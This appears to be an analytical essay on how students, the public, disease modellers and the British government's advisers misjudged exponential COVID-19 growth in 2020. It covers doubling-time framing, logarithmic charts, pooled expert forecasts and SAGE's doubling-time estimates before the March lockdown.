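Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, questioned 459 students at Swiss universities on 25 and 26 March 2020, after Switzerland had closed its schools and non-essential shops. They excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The students imagined a country with 974 infections. Without measures, the number would grow by 26% a day and reach about a million in 30 days. Measures such as hand-washing and social distancing would slow the growth to 9% a day, limit infections to about 13,000 after 30 days and delay the millionth infection by about 50 days.

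Each student estimated how the disease would spread with and without the measures, and how much the measures would achieve. The researchers randomly gave each student one of four versions of these questions. Two versions stated growth as a daily rate and two as a doubling time. Within each pair, one version asked for the number of infections after 30 days and the other for the time until a million people had caught the disease. The table gives the median answers.

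| Growth stated as | Students estimated | Without measures | With measures | Achieved by the measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% or 9% a day | Cases after 30 days | 15,000 | 5,000 | 8,600 avoided |
| Doubling every 3 or 8 days | Cases after 30 days | 256,000 | 15,000 | 82,000 avoided |
| *Correct answer* | | *1,000,000* | *13,000* | *985,000 avoided* |
| 26% or 9% a day | Days until a million cases | 30 | 90 | 60 gained |
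| Doubling every 3 or 8 days | Days until a million cases | 30 | 80 | 50 gained |
| *Correct answer* | | *30* | *80* | *50 gained* |

The researchers asked the students not to use calculators and paid everyone the same 10 francs, so nobody gained by cheating.

Among students who read that cases were growing by 26% a day, 90% underestimated the number after 30 days. Their median estimate was 15,000, not far above the 8,600 or so that linear growth would give. On Levy and Tasoff's scale from linear to exponential, that median corresponds to an α of about 0.3, compared with 0.53 for Americans answering questions about savings. The students expected about as many cases from the fast epidemic as the slow one would actually produce.

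Students did much better with doubling times. The median answer rose to 256,000, and the share who answered too low fell to 67%. That median was still about two doublings short of the ten that occur in 30 days. Doubling a number ten times in one's head is also much easier than multiplying it by 1.26 thirty times.

In 2021, Schonger and Sele published a second analysis, using data that they say come from the same experiment. It gives the same dates and covers 116 students who saw growth rates and 111 who saw doubling times, the same sizes as the two groups that estimated case numbers in the first paper. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence that doubling times help. The second paper adds some analysis and advice, including the rule of 72 for anyone who has only a growth rate. Dividing 72 by the daily percentage gives the approximate doubling time, which is 2.8 days for 26%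 and 8 days for 9%.

Students who estimated a length of time did much better. Their median answer for the fast epidemic was exactly right, whether they had read a growth rate or a doubling time. A straight-line projection from 974 cases would have taken almost 11 years to reach a million, so these students were not thinking linearly.

A median can be correct even if most students were wrong, as long as the answers that were too long and too short roughly balanced. Schonger and Sele compare the versions by the share of biased answers and count an estimate of time as biased only if it is too long, so a guess of one week would count as unbiased. Weeks and months were also natural units to guess in, because the real epidemic was moving that fast. Asking about time had a smaller advantage for the slow epidemic. The median among students who had read growth rates for that epidemic was 90 days instead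 of the correct 80, and 54% gave answers that were too long.

Errors also look smaller when measured in time rather than in cases. If cases double every three days, a person whose estimate is two doublings too low is wrong by a factor of four about cases, but by only six days about when the millionth case will arrive. Dates may therefore be a good way to warn the public, though a hospital manager deciding how many beds to prepare still needs the number of cases.

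### Underestimating what distancing achieves

Schonger and Sele call underestimating the benefit of slowing an epidemic "mitigation bias." Students who saw growth rates gave a median estimate of 8,600 infections prevented by mitigation measures. The correct answer was about 986,000 out of a million, and 94% of students answered too low. Using doubling times instead raised the median to 82,000, but 87% still answered too low.

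The students' answers were too low even by their own forecasts, so they can't be explained only by underestimating the epidemic, which limits how many infections people think can be prevented. Among those who answered the question about measures first, 66% of the growth-rate group and 76% of the doubling-time group gave a smaller number than the difference between their own two forecasts.

The 2021 analysis estimates the size of the gap. A consistent student whose forecasts with and without measures differed by 1,000 cases would say that the measures avoid 1,000 cases. For every 1,000 cases of difference between the forecasts, students' estimates of the cases avoided rose by only about 370 in the growth-rate group and about 140 in the doubling-time group. Among students who had made the two forecasts first, the figures were 690 and 810. The exact values are uncertain because each regression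 rests on 50 students or fewer, after Schonger and Sele had excluded some odd answers. But the order had a large effect, which suggests that many people don't think of the benefit as a difference between two epidemics unless something prompts them to. Officials could prompt them by publishing both forecasts side by side.

After 30 days, lowering the daily growth rate from 26% to 9% leaves an epidemic at a little over 1% of the size it would otherwise have reached. Underestimating this effect matters for policy because a government usually has to choose between faster and slower growth rather than between growth and none. A voter who accepts that a million people will be infected if the shops stay open may still oppose closing them if they think this would prevent only a few thousand infections.

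The estimates of time showed no such bias on average. The median student given doubling times correctly estimated that the measures would gain 50 days, while the median student given growth rates overestimated the gain at 60 days. Even so, 36% of the students given doubling times and 44% of those given growth rates underestimated it. Schonger and Sele conclude that combining doubling times with a question about time "fully eliminates" mitigation bias, but this is true only of the median estimate.

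The size and direction of the error also depended on how fast the disease was spreading. When the students forecast the slow epidemic from a doubling time of eight days, their median was 15,000 cases, slightly above the correct 13,000, and only 41% answered too low. They may have rounded the 3.75 doublings in thirty days up to four, which would turn 1,000 cases into 16,000. Officials therefore can't correct for the public's error by multiplying every guess by the same number.

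In the two groups that estimated case numbers, 83% and 91% of the students thought that other participants had answered too low, but most of them had done so themselves. Knowing that people underestimate growth may be of little use without a number or a method, such as the doubling time or the three-day steps that helped the Americans in the studies by Lammers and colleagues.

Schonger and Sele recommend telling the public how much time distancing gains, which would probably give people a more accurate idea of its effect. It is unclear whether this would also persuade people, because Schonger and Sele did not ask whether the students supported the measures. "The measures will gain us 50 days" might sound less impressive than "the measures will prevent 985,000 infections", or might suggest that the million cases will come anyway.

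### Reading a logarithmic chart

On a chart with a linear vertical axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the step from 0 to 100 cases is as tall as the step from 900 to 1,000. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Steady exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line. A steeper line means faster growth, and the line bends towards the horizontal as soon as growth slows. Logarithmic charts are convenient for epidemiologists, and the *Financial Times* and the *New York Times* used them in 2020.

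The economist Irving Fisher recommended logarithmic scales in 1917, writing that once a reader is accustomed to one, "it never misleads". Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) quote him in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, but their own experiment suggests that most readers are not accustomed to such scales. For the full report, *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 Americans a chart of US COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April. Half of the participants saw it with a linear axis and half with a logarithmic one. They were then asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April.

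When asked which of two periods had more deaths, about 84% of those who saw the linear chart answered correctly, compared with about 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one, which is worse than guessing. The mistake is understandable because the line was flatter in the second period, when deaths were growing at a slower rate, even though there were more of them. The gap was much wider for a second chart about an invented infection, which people couldn't have known about from the news. Romano and colleagues' regression implies that about 92% of the linear group and only 10% of the logarithmic group read that chart correctly. Both groups were similarly confident in their answers.

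In a study of Lithuanian students, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found the same difficulty, but also a task for which the logarithmic chart worked better. The chart had curves of invented daily cases for a large outbreak in Spain, a similar one that started later in the Czech Republic, and a small one in Finland. The table gives the share of correct answers to the first four questions.

| Question | Linear chart | Logarithmic chart |
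|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| In which of two periods did Spain's daily cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

The first three questions are about reading values, and people tend to read a logarithmic axis as if it were linear. For instance, many students read a point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 as 500, when it is about 300. The fourth question is about where the curve is going. On the linear chart, the early Czech outbreak lay near the bottom and looked like Finland's, but on the logarithmic chart its slope was visibly the same as Spain's.

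The students then had a two-slide lesson and answered again, with more labels and gridlines on the charts. On the logarithmic chart, the computer science students' score on the first question rose from 35% to 89%, while the language students' score rose only from 50% to 58%. On the linear chart, correct answers to the fourth question rose from about 61% to 93%. Every student took the lesson, so the study can't separate its effect from that of the extra labels or of having a second try. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suggest that telling students to look more carefully might have helped as much.

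### Predicting from a logarithmic chart

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues propose that researchers reached opposite conclusions about the two kinds of chart because some tested reading and others tested prediction. An Austrian experiment by Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), reported in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, fits this explanation well. They recruited 122 volunteers through social media in April 2020 and explained logarithmic scales to them. Each volunteer then saw the first 20 days of several invented epidemics and guessed the number of cases on day 30.

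The researchers varied the scale of the vertical axis, which was linear or logarithmic, and its maximum, which was 1,000 or 10,000 cases. The 10,000-case axis imitated newspaper charts that compared a country with Italy, where the epidemic was much further along. When the disease grew by an average of 31% a day, predictions from logarithmic charts were close to correct, and those from linear charts were significantly lower. Predictions from logarithmic charts were also better at 34%. At 36% and 37%, only the linear chart with the 10,000-case axis, on which an early outbreak looks almost flat, led to clearly worse predictions. The result at 38% was similar but of borderline significance. The axis maximum did not affect predictions from logarithmic charts.

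But Romano and colleagues also asked for a prediction, and their logarithmic group did worse. On 18 April, the United States had 39,014 deaths. For a week later, the linear group predicted an average of 63,429 and the logarithmic group 71,250. The actual number was 54,256. The regression implies that about 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group gave a prediction within the 95% range of the researchers' forecasting model. The distinction between reading a graph and predicting from it does not explain why the logarithmic group did worse.

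A more likely explanation is that logarithmic charts lead people to make higher predictions regardless of the true number. In the Lithuanian study, the correct number of Czech cases on day 10 was 640. Students who saw the linear chart guessed well below that, and those who saw the logarithmic chart guessed above it. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues note that Ciccione and colleagues had also found overestimates with logarithmic charts. For the fast-growing epidemics in Hutzler and colleagues' study, this effect offset the usual underestimate. American deaths in mid-April, however, were doubling only about every 15 days and slowing, so even the linear group guessed too high, and the logarithmic group's guesses were further off. Romano and colleagues suggest that readers may start their guesses from the top of the logarithmic axis, which is a very high number.

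For *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, Ryan and Evers (2021) asked 266 people on Mechanical Turk to predict cases in the United States, Singapore, Japan and Poland up to ten days ahead, and another 403 to do the same for an invented country with perfectly exponential growth. In the first study 77% of predictions were too low, and in the second 72%. A logarithmic axis did not significantly change the average prediction in either study, but it made overestimates more common in the first and rarer in the second.

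Ryan and Evers nevertheless conclude that people predict less accurately from logarithmic charts, because the errors were larger on average. The analysis they had registered in advance found no significant difference in either study, and they reached their conclusion with a different one. They argue that the registered analysis left in wildly wrong answers and compared one question at a time, which made differences hard to detect. These objections are reasonable, and the errors were larger again in a later study with 891 people. Still, researchers register their analyses in advance because it is easy to find good reasons for a different one after seeing the data.

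People may forecast better from a table than from a line graph. In three experiments reported in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID‑19?*, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022) gave 1,565 people five weeks of case counts. Those who saw a table forecast more accurately than those who saw a line graph, but were less confident. Banerjee and colleagues' participants had also done better with numbers than with a graph.

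### Charts and support for lockdowns

The studies disagree most about whether a graph's scale affects people's views on policy. Ryan and Evers showed 891 people charts of four countries' cases and asked how fast cases would grow, how dangerous the situation was and whether the government should ban gatherings and close businesses. People who saw logarithmic axes gave lower ratings on every question. They were also less inclined to wear masks more often or keep more distance from others. The effects ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5 of a point on seven-point scales. This time the results held up under the preregistered analyses.

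Romano and colleagues also report that the scale changed people's preferences, but their evidence for this is much weaker. Before any adjustment, the two randomly assigned groups hardly differed in their support for closing non-essential businesses (P = 0.62) or in how often they would wear a mask (P = 0.97). The linear group wanted businesses to stay closed about two days longer, on top of about 65, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The differences that Romano and colleagues report appeared only after they adjusted for other variables. The linear group then wanted to reopen about two weeks later, supported closing businesses less and would wear masks less often.

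Their adjustments include whether each person read the charts correctly. People answered those questions after seeing the charts, and the scale strongly affected their answers. Comparing people with the same answers therefore means comparing the few who understood the logarithmic chart with the many who understood the linear one. These are probably different kinds of people, so random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable. The unadjusted comparison is more trustworthy. It shows no sign that the chart affected support for these policies, but there is a hint that people who saw the linear chart were more worried about the health crisis (P = 0.08).

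Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, surveyed 2,500 people in Canada between 3 and 5 April 2020. A third saw Canada's cumulative cases on a linear axis, a third saw them on a logarithmic axis, and the rest saw no chart. All three groups supported the instruction to stay at home about equally and expected to wait about equally long before nearly everyone could return to work. Age, gender, education and region made little difference either.

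Sevi and colleagues offer two explanations but say they can't choose between them. Canadians may already have made up their minds, or they may have seen so many charts of both kinds that another one added nothing. The survey also left little room for support to rise, since 54% of respondents gave the maximum score of 10. But this can't explain why expectations about returning to work didn't change, because those answers had no such ceiling.

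The results may conflict partly because the studies asked different questions. Ryan and Evers asked people to judge a country whose chart they had just seen, and told them to base their answers about masks and distancing on the graph. The Canadian participants gave their general opinion of a policy they were already living under. A flatter line could easily lower answers to the first kind of question without affecting answers to the second. On the present evidence, the choice of scale probably had little effect on support for lockdowns once they were in force. It might have mattered more in February or early March, when most people had seen few charts and had not yet formed an opinion, but all three groups of researchers ran their experiments too late to test this.

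## What disease modellers predicted in early 2020

Most participants in the studies so far were students, online workers or members of survey panels. Disease modellers routinely work with exponential growth, so if they also forecast too few cases, difficulty with compounding is a less likely cause of their error. Two teams collected forecasts from experts in the spring of 2020, and the typical forecast in both sets was too low.

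### Pooling the forecasts of 41 modellers

In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) describe 13 weekly surveys they ran between 18 February and 12 May 2020. They invited 72 people who had spent much of their careers building or interpreting models of infectious disease. Of these, 41 took part, and 15 to 22 answered each week. State and federal health agencies received the results every week.

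For most of the early questions, each modeller gave the smallest, most likely and largest value they expected. McAndrew and Reich turned the three numbers into a triangular probability distribution, which climbs from zero at the smallest value to a peak at the most likely one and falls back to zero at the largest. They then averaged the distributions of all E modellers, giving everyone the same weight:

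f(x) = (1/E) × [f1(x) + f2(x) + … + fE(x)]

This average, called a linear pool, preserves the disagreement between modellers. Suppose one modeller is sure that the count will be between 1,000 and 3,000, and another is sure that it will be between 5,000 and 9,000. The pool gives each range a 50% chance and gives no chance to 4,500, the average of their best guesses. McAndrew and Reich also tried giving more weight to people with better records, but this did not significantly improve the forecasts, because nobody was consistently good.

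### Cases one week ahead

Each Monday and Tuesday, the modellers forecast how many cases the United States would have confirmed in total by Sunday. The median of their pooled forecast was 51% too low on average in the first four surveys, and off by 2.5% on average in the other nine. The pooled 90% interval contained the true count all 13 times. McAndrew and Reich suggest that the intervals may have been too wide, though well-calibrated 90% intervals would contain all 13 counts about a quarter of the time.

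The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the 2.5% averages positive and negative errors, which partly cancel. For the fifth survey, on 16 and 17 March, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) report in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* that the 80% interval published at the time for Sunday 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180 cases. The actual count was 33,404. The median must therefore have been at least 28% too low, and the other eight forecasts must have been too high on average.

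Forecasting also got easier as transmission slowed. *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19 transmission* (Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues, 2020) estimates that by 5 April each case was infecting fewer than one other person on average in 24 of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Once the number of new cases per day levels off, the running total rises in a straight line, and even someone with a severe exponential growth bias will forecast it correctly. A large total also makes errors in forecasting new cases look small. The count on 20 April was 751,062, so if another 200,000 cases were added that week, a modeller who expected half as many would underestimate the new total by only about a tenth.

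McAndrew and Reich suggest that weekly feedback on past forecasts, which began on 9 March, helped. It may have, but every modeller could see the feedback, so there is no comparison group.

Individual modellers did much worse than the pool. McAndrew and Reich compared them with an imaginary "unskilled forecaster" who spreads the probability evenly between the lowest and highest values that anyone proposed. The median modeller did worse than this forecaster in the first five surveys. In the survey of 16 and 17 March, 15 of the 18 modellers gave a highest figure for 29 March that was below the actual count of 139,061.

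### A growth error or a testing error

According to a copy of that survey's summary, posted on a web forum under the heading *expert opinions*, the modellers expected cases to triple within a week. The post is anonymous, but a tripling fits the middle of the published interval. The table compares it with two mechanical forecasts based on the counts in Fetzer and colleagues' paper. Those counts had been doubling about every 2.3 days and reached 4,576 on 16 March.

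| Forecast for 22 March | Cases |
|---|---|
| Adding the latest day's rise six times | 11,700 |
| Threefold rise, as the modellers expected | 13,700 |
| Doubling every 2.3 days | 27,900 |
| Recorded | 33,404 |

The modellers' central forecast was barely above a straight-line projection, which looks like exponential growth bias. Because of the reporting lag, distancing that began that week could hardly have affected the counts by Sunday, so it doesn't explain the low forecast.

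Testing is the main alternative explanation. At first, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had to process all American tests itself, and only people who had travelled to affected countries or been in contact with a known case could get one. As testing expanded, it picked up infections that would previously have gone uncounted, so reported cases rose faster than infections. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* (Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the United States had detected 9 in every 1,000 infections by 8 March and 17 in every 1,000 by 14 March. A modeller who forecast infections perfectly over those six days but assumed a constant detection rate would have predicted 47% too few cases, close to the average error of 51%. But this is only one of the four weeks, and the estimates are very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1 to 35 and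 2 to 55 per 1,000.

Pitzer and colleagues disagree, concluding that the national case count gave a fair picture of growth. They simulated epidemics with changing test rules and found that the percentage of positive tests tends to rise when health services detect a growing share of infections. In the United States, that percentage fell from 20–25% in early March to about 15% in mid-March, so they conclude that laboratories were simply running more tests. However, their simulation varies the number of tests separately from the share of infections detected. In March 2020 the two probably rose together, since people with symptoms but no travel history could get a test more easily later in the month.

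Comparisons between places don't settle it either. *Benchmarking the Covid-19 pandemic across countries and states in the USA* reports that, early in the pandemic, a 10% increase in testing was associated with about 9% more reported cases across countries but less than 2% more across American states. Places with worse outbreaks also have more reason to test.

Good forecasters from outside epidemiology made similar mistakes. On 13 March, the Superforecasters, a group chosen for their record on geopolitical questions, gave an 86% chance that the World Health Organization would report between 100,000 and 200,000 cases worldwide by 20 March, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020). They gave a 13% chance to a higher figure, and the count reached about 234,000. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the typical forecast for the Americas was too low by a factor of about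 six, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *Peter's COVID Consolidated Brief for 2 April*. Another commenter, who had also forecast badly, blamed the rapid growth of testing in New York.

The brief argues that extending the exponential trend did much better than the experts. This weakens the excuse that testing was growing, because the trend in reported cases already included the effect of that growth. Modellers were asked to predict reported cases, so they could have extended the curve without knowing why it was so steep.

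They may instead have distrusted the curve and relied on estimates from China. Pitzer and colleagues cite early analyses which estimated that each case infected 2.24 to 3.58 other people, with about eight days between one case and the next. If people are not yet infectious for about half of that interval, infections double every three to six days. A threefold rise in a week means doubling every 4.4 days, so a modeller who trusted those estimates and compounded them correctly would have forecast much the same growth.

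This seems more likely to me than that professional modellers were drawing straight lines, but nobody recorded the doubling times they had in mind.

 

### The infections that the counts missed

The modellers knew that case counts left out most infections. In seven surveys between 2 March and 27 April, their median estimate of the share detected ranged from 6% to 16%. Their estimate for 15 March was 12%, which Business Insider's *More than a dozen researchers predicted how the US's coronavirus outbreak will end* converts into about 29,000 undiagnosed infections. With Davis and colleagues' figure of 1.7%, the same case count would imply roughly 230,000.

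McAndrew and Reich found that three of four estimates made in early 2021 were substantially higher than what the modellers had believed in early 2020. For early March, they were 100 to 1,000 times higher. The modellers' figures agreed with the computer models available at the time, perhaps because the modellers had relied on those models.

This error was much larger than the one about weekly cases. Like forgetting the reporting lag, it would have left an official several doublings behind the epidemic even if they had the growth rate exactly right.

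### American deaths by the end of the year

Five times between 16 March and 4 May, the modellers forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020. The median of their pooled forecasts ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000. The COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort to collect state data, recorded 336,802 deaths, so the median forecasts were between about a quarter and a half too low. McAndrew's *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19* shows that the question began with the annual death toll from flu, 11,000 to 95,000, which may have pulled the answers down.

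All five of the pool's intervals contained the recorded total. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the pool gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. Later that month, a computer model used by the federal government predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

These forecasts are poor evidence of exponential growth bias, because the total for the year depended on what governments and the public would do. McAndrew told Business Insider that he had not asked the modellers to allow for distancing, though they were free to. They also gave a 73% chance of a second wave between August and December.

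Forecasts of deaths over a few weeks are a slightly better way to judge the modellers than forecasts of cases, because death counts depend less on how many people are tested. In an April survey described in the Pulitzer Center's *Surveys of Infectious Disease Experts Aim to Predict COVID-19's Toll*, the modellers forecast an average of 74,631 US deaths by 1 June. The country passed 100,000 before the end of May. The fastest growth was over by April, so the modellers may have expected deaths to fall faster than they did, rather than underestimated exponential growth.

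### British experts and the British public

Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople four questions, surveying almost everyone between 7 and 12 April 2020. They recruited the experts through social media and defined "expert" broadly. The experts included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians and 19 epidemiologists, with some people in more than one category. Everyone gave a best guess and then a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

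The table shows the median guesses and, in brackets, the share of people whose range contained the outcome. The numerate laypeople are the 524 who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

| By 31 December 2020 | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) | 75,346 |
| Infections in the UK | 4,000,000 (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) | 6,385,254 |
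| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) | 4.55 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) | 11.8 |

Only the death figure is a direct count, and it covers people who died within 28 days of a positive test. Recchia and colleagues took the fatality rates from an Imperial College London estimate, then estimated infections by dividing the deaths by the British rate. The death count leaves out people who died without being tested, so the experts' forecast of deaths may have been even further off.

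Experts were more accurate than laypeople on every question, but by widely varying margins. Their median prediction for deaths was only 5,000 higher than that of the numerate laypeople, and both were less than half the true figure. Their median for infections was five times that of the numerate laypeople. The experts knew that official counts miss most infections, whereas many laypeople seem to have equated infections with confirmed cases, which also makes the disease look far deadlier than it is.

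As with the American death forecasts, a low guess here does not necessarily mean that someone misjudged growth. Britain had been in lockdown for two weeks when the experts answered. The official count reached about 40,000 deaths by the summer, and most of the remaining deaths came in the autumn and winter. An expert who expected no second wave would therefore have guessed far too low, even if they had understood the spring epidemic perfectly.

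Recchia and colleagues cite a German survey in which members of the public estimated in mid-March 2020 how many Germans would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The death toll passed the median estimate 16 days later.

### What a minister could have used

A well-calibrated person's 75% ranges should contain the outcome about three times in four. On average, the British experts' ranges contained it 1.8 times in four, numerate laypeople's 0.7 times, and all laypeople's 0.5 times. Recchia and colleagues asked for the best guess first, which tends to make people's ranges narrower, and did not reward accuracy. Even so, a minister who asked one of these experts in April for a likely range of deaths would have received a wrong one almost two times in three.

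The American pool was more useful because it combined many narrow ranges that differed from one another. A minister who saw only its central forecast in mid-March, 195,000 deaths, would have planned for too small an epidemic. But the pool also showed a 45% chance of more than 250,000 deaths, which was good reason to act at once. That probability mattered more for policy than the central forecast, because preparing for too few deaths is usually a worse mistake than preparing for too many.

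But the pool's 90% interval on 16 March was also extremely wide, running from 6,000 deaths, fewer than in a mild flu season, to more than a million. A minister who did not want to close anything could have pointed to the low end. The probabilities of passing particular thresholds are harder to misuse this way, because a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths is difficult to present as reassuring.

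In March, the pooled forecasts were a poor guide to the following week's cases, and a minister would have done better to extend the recent curve. The British government had its own modelling group, whose members saw more data than most of the experts in either study, and Recchia and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to such advisers.

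## The British government from January to 23 March 2020

In early February 2020, the British government's modellers had a nearly correct estimate of COVID-19's doubling time. Their estimate became longer and less accurate as the epidemic took hold in Britain. They did not shorten it until 20 March, three days before Prime Minister Boris Johnson imposed a lockdown.

The government took its scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), chaired by Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser. A subgroup of disease modellers, SPI-M-O, supplied projections. Both groups kept dated records of what they believed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry led by Baroness Hallett, published its report on the government's decisions in November 2025.

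### The lost month

On 28 January, according to *SAGE 2 minutes* (2020), SAGE agreed to adapt the infection-control guidance for pandemic influenza. On 3 February, SPI-M-O (2020) put the doubling time in Hubei, the Chinese province where the outbreak began, at three to five days. A week later, SPI-M-O gave the same figure and warned of a "realistic probability" that isolation and contact tracing would fail to contain outbreaks outside China. On 17 February, SPI-M-O calculated that about 80% of the British population would catch the virus if each case infected two to three others, as cases in Wuhan did at first.

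These figures were enough to work out how little time there was. If Britain had 1,000 infections and the number doubled every three to five days, 80% of the population would be infected in seven to eleven weeks, or somewhat longer because immunity would slow the growth.

The advice on what to do was much less urgent. On 11 February, SAGE wanted the government to keep planning with influenza assumptions (*SAGE 6 minutes*, 2020). On 20 February, it thought it essential to understand how well surveillance could detect an epidemic before considering measures to slow one (*SAGE 9 minutes*, 2020).

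In *Module 2 Report*, Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month". She found that the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland knew that up to 80% of people could be infected in the reasonable worst case, with very many deaths, but did not speed up their response. The official figure for the doubling time in February was about right, so an error in it can't explain why they didn't act faster.

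### From 10 to 23 March

On 10 March, SAGE thought Britain might have 5,000 to 10,000 cases and was four to five weeks behind Italy. According to *SAGE 14 minutes* (2020), the peak was 10 to 14 weeks away if the government did nothing. SAGE was considering three measures: isolating people with symptoms, isolating their whole households, and social distancing for people aged 70 and over and other vulnerable people. The first would start once about 100 people in total had needed intensive care, which SAGE expected within ten days. The other two would start one to three weeks later, when that total was between 100 and 300.

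This schedule lasted three days. By 13 March, SAGE had realised that its modellers were using data five to seven days old. In *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), it concluded that Britain probably had more cases than it had thought and "may" be further ahead on the epidemic curve. A version restricted to the government and SAGE participants, *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 13th March 2020* (2020), left out the "may". In both versions, SAGE still expected broadly the same trajectory and time to peak. It now supported household isolation as soon as practically possible.

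On 16 March, SAGE asked for additional distancing measures "as soon as possible". *SAGE 16 minutes* (2020) attributes the change to accumulating data, including data on the health service's intensive care capacity. SAGE estimated, with great uncertainty, that 5,000 to 10,000 people were catching the virus every day. The government announced household quarantine and general social distancing the same day, but only as advice.

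Two days later, SAGE recommended closing schools across the country. It cut its estimate of the lag behind Italy to two to four weeks but kept the doubling time at five to seven days, according to *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020). It expected the measures already announced to have a significant effect if people complied.

The modellers revised their estimate of the growth rate on 20 March. SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) estimated that intensive care cases were doubling every three to five days. The modellers thought London would very likely run out of intensive care beds by the end of the month even if the government took further measures that day. SAGE adopted a similar doubling time on 23 March, and the lockdown began that evening.

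| Date | Group | Doubling time | Lag behind Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–17 February | SPI-M-O | 3–5 days (Hubei) | – |
| 2 March | SPI-M-O | 4–6 days (Wuhan) | – |
| 10 March | SAGE | – | 4–5 weeks |
| 16 March | SAGE | 5–6 days (UK cases) | – |
| 18 March | SAGE | 5–7 days (UK cases) | 2–4 weeks |
| 20 March | SPI-M-O | 3–5 days (UK intensive care) | – |
| 23 March | SAGE | 3–4 days (UK intensive care) | – |

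On 25 March, SPI-M-O agreed that the doubling time affected the severity of the worst case more than any other epidemiological factor, and that 3.3 days was a prudent figure for planning.

### Five days or three

The table shows how 10,000 infections would grow at the doubling times that SAGE and its modellers were using.

| Doubling time | Infections after two weeks | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
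| 7 days | 40,000 | 23 days |
| 5 days | 70,000 | 17 days |
| 3 days | 254,000 | 10 days |

If cases double every three days rather than every five, the two-week projection is 3.6 times as large, and the peak comes in roughly six to eight weeks instead of ten to fourteen. Intensive care cases rise from 100 to 300 in less than five days instead of about eight. SAGE's two later measures would have been due almost as soon as the first had started.

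Overestimating the doubling time also makes the current epidemic look smaller. Britain had reported ten deaths by 12 March. By the earlier rough calculation, that implies about 128,000 infections if they doubled every three days, but only about 18,000 if they doubled every five. SAGE's figure of 5,000 to 10,000 on 10 March is much closer to the lower number.

SAGE's estimate of Britain's lag behind Italy could contain the same error. Two countries on the same curve stay the same number of weeks apart, so SAGE was correcting its estimate when it shortened the lag within eight days. If Italy had 25 times as many infections as Britain, Britain would be 23 days behind if infections doubled every five days, and 14 days behind if they doubled every three. SAGE did not record how it calculated the lag, and better counts of British cases would also have shortened it.

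SAGE expected to wait two to three weeks to see whether any measure was working. In that time, an unchecked epidemic grows 7-fold to 18-fold if it doubles every five days, and 25-fold to 128-fold if it doubles every three. Adding measures one by one and watching their effect was therefore risky at the slower rate and hardly possible at the faster one.

### Why the official figure was too long

The government's advisers modelled exponential growth correctly but used a growth rate that was too low. In *UK covid-19 predictions*, a paper written for SAGE around 20 March, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues estimated the British doubling time at under three days and tried to explain why earlier estimates had been longer.

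Their theory, which they said they still had to verify, was that the early data from Wuhan were misleading because many people left the city for the Chinese New Year. Infected people who left were no longer counted there, so the observed growth rate was the true rate minus the rate of departure. Pellis and colleagues had used the Wuhan data to estimate a growth rate of 0.18 a day, a doubling time of 3.85 days. For China as a whole, which few people were leaving, it was 0.22 to 0.24 a day, a doubling time of about three days.

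Even the uncorrected Wuhan figure is shorter than the five to seven days in SAGE's minutes of 18 March, so something else must also have lengthened the estimate. One candidate is the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. The modellers had been using 2.4, which corresponds to a doubling time of about five days under Pellis and colleagues' assumptions about how long people are infectious. Under the same assumptions, a doubling time of 2.77 days requires a reproduction number of about 4.5. A modeller who calculated the doubling time from the Chinese reproduction number would have got roughly SAGE's answer.

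British case counts suggested faster growth, rising from 590 on 12 March to 1,950 on 17 March, a doubling time of 2.9 days. Health officials had stopped testing in the community on 13 March, which should have slowed the rise in confirmed cases, though they were also testing more hospital patients. SAGE had some reason to distrust such counts, but Pellis and colleagues found that hospital admissions and deaths in Europe, which changes in testing affect much less, were growing at about the same rate as cases.

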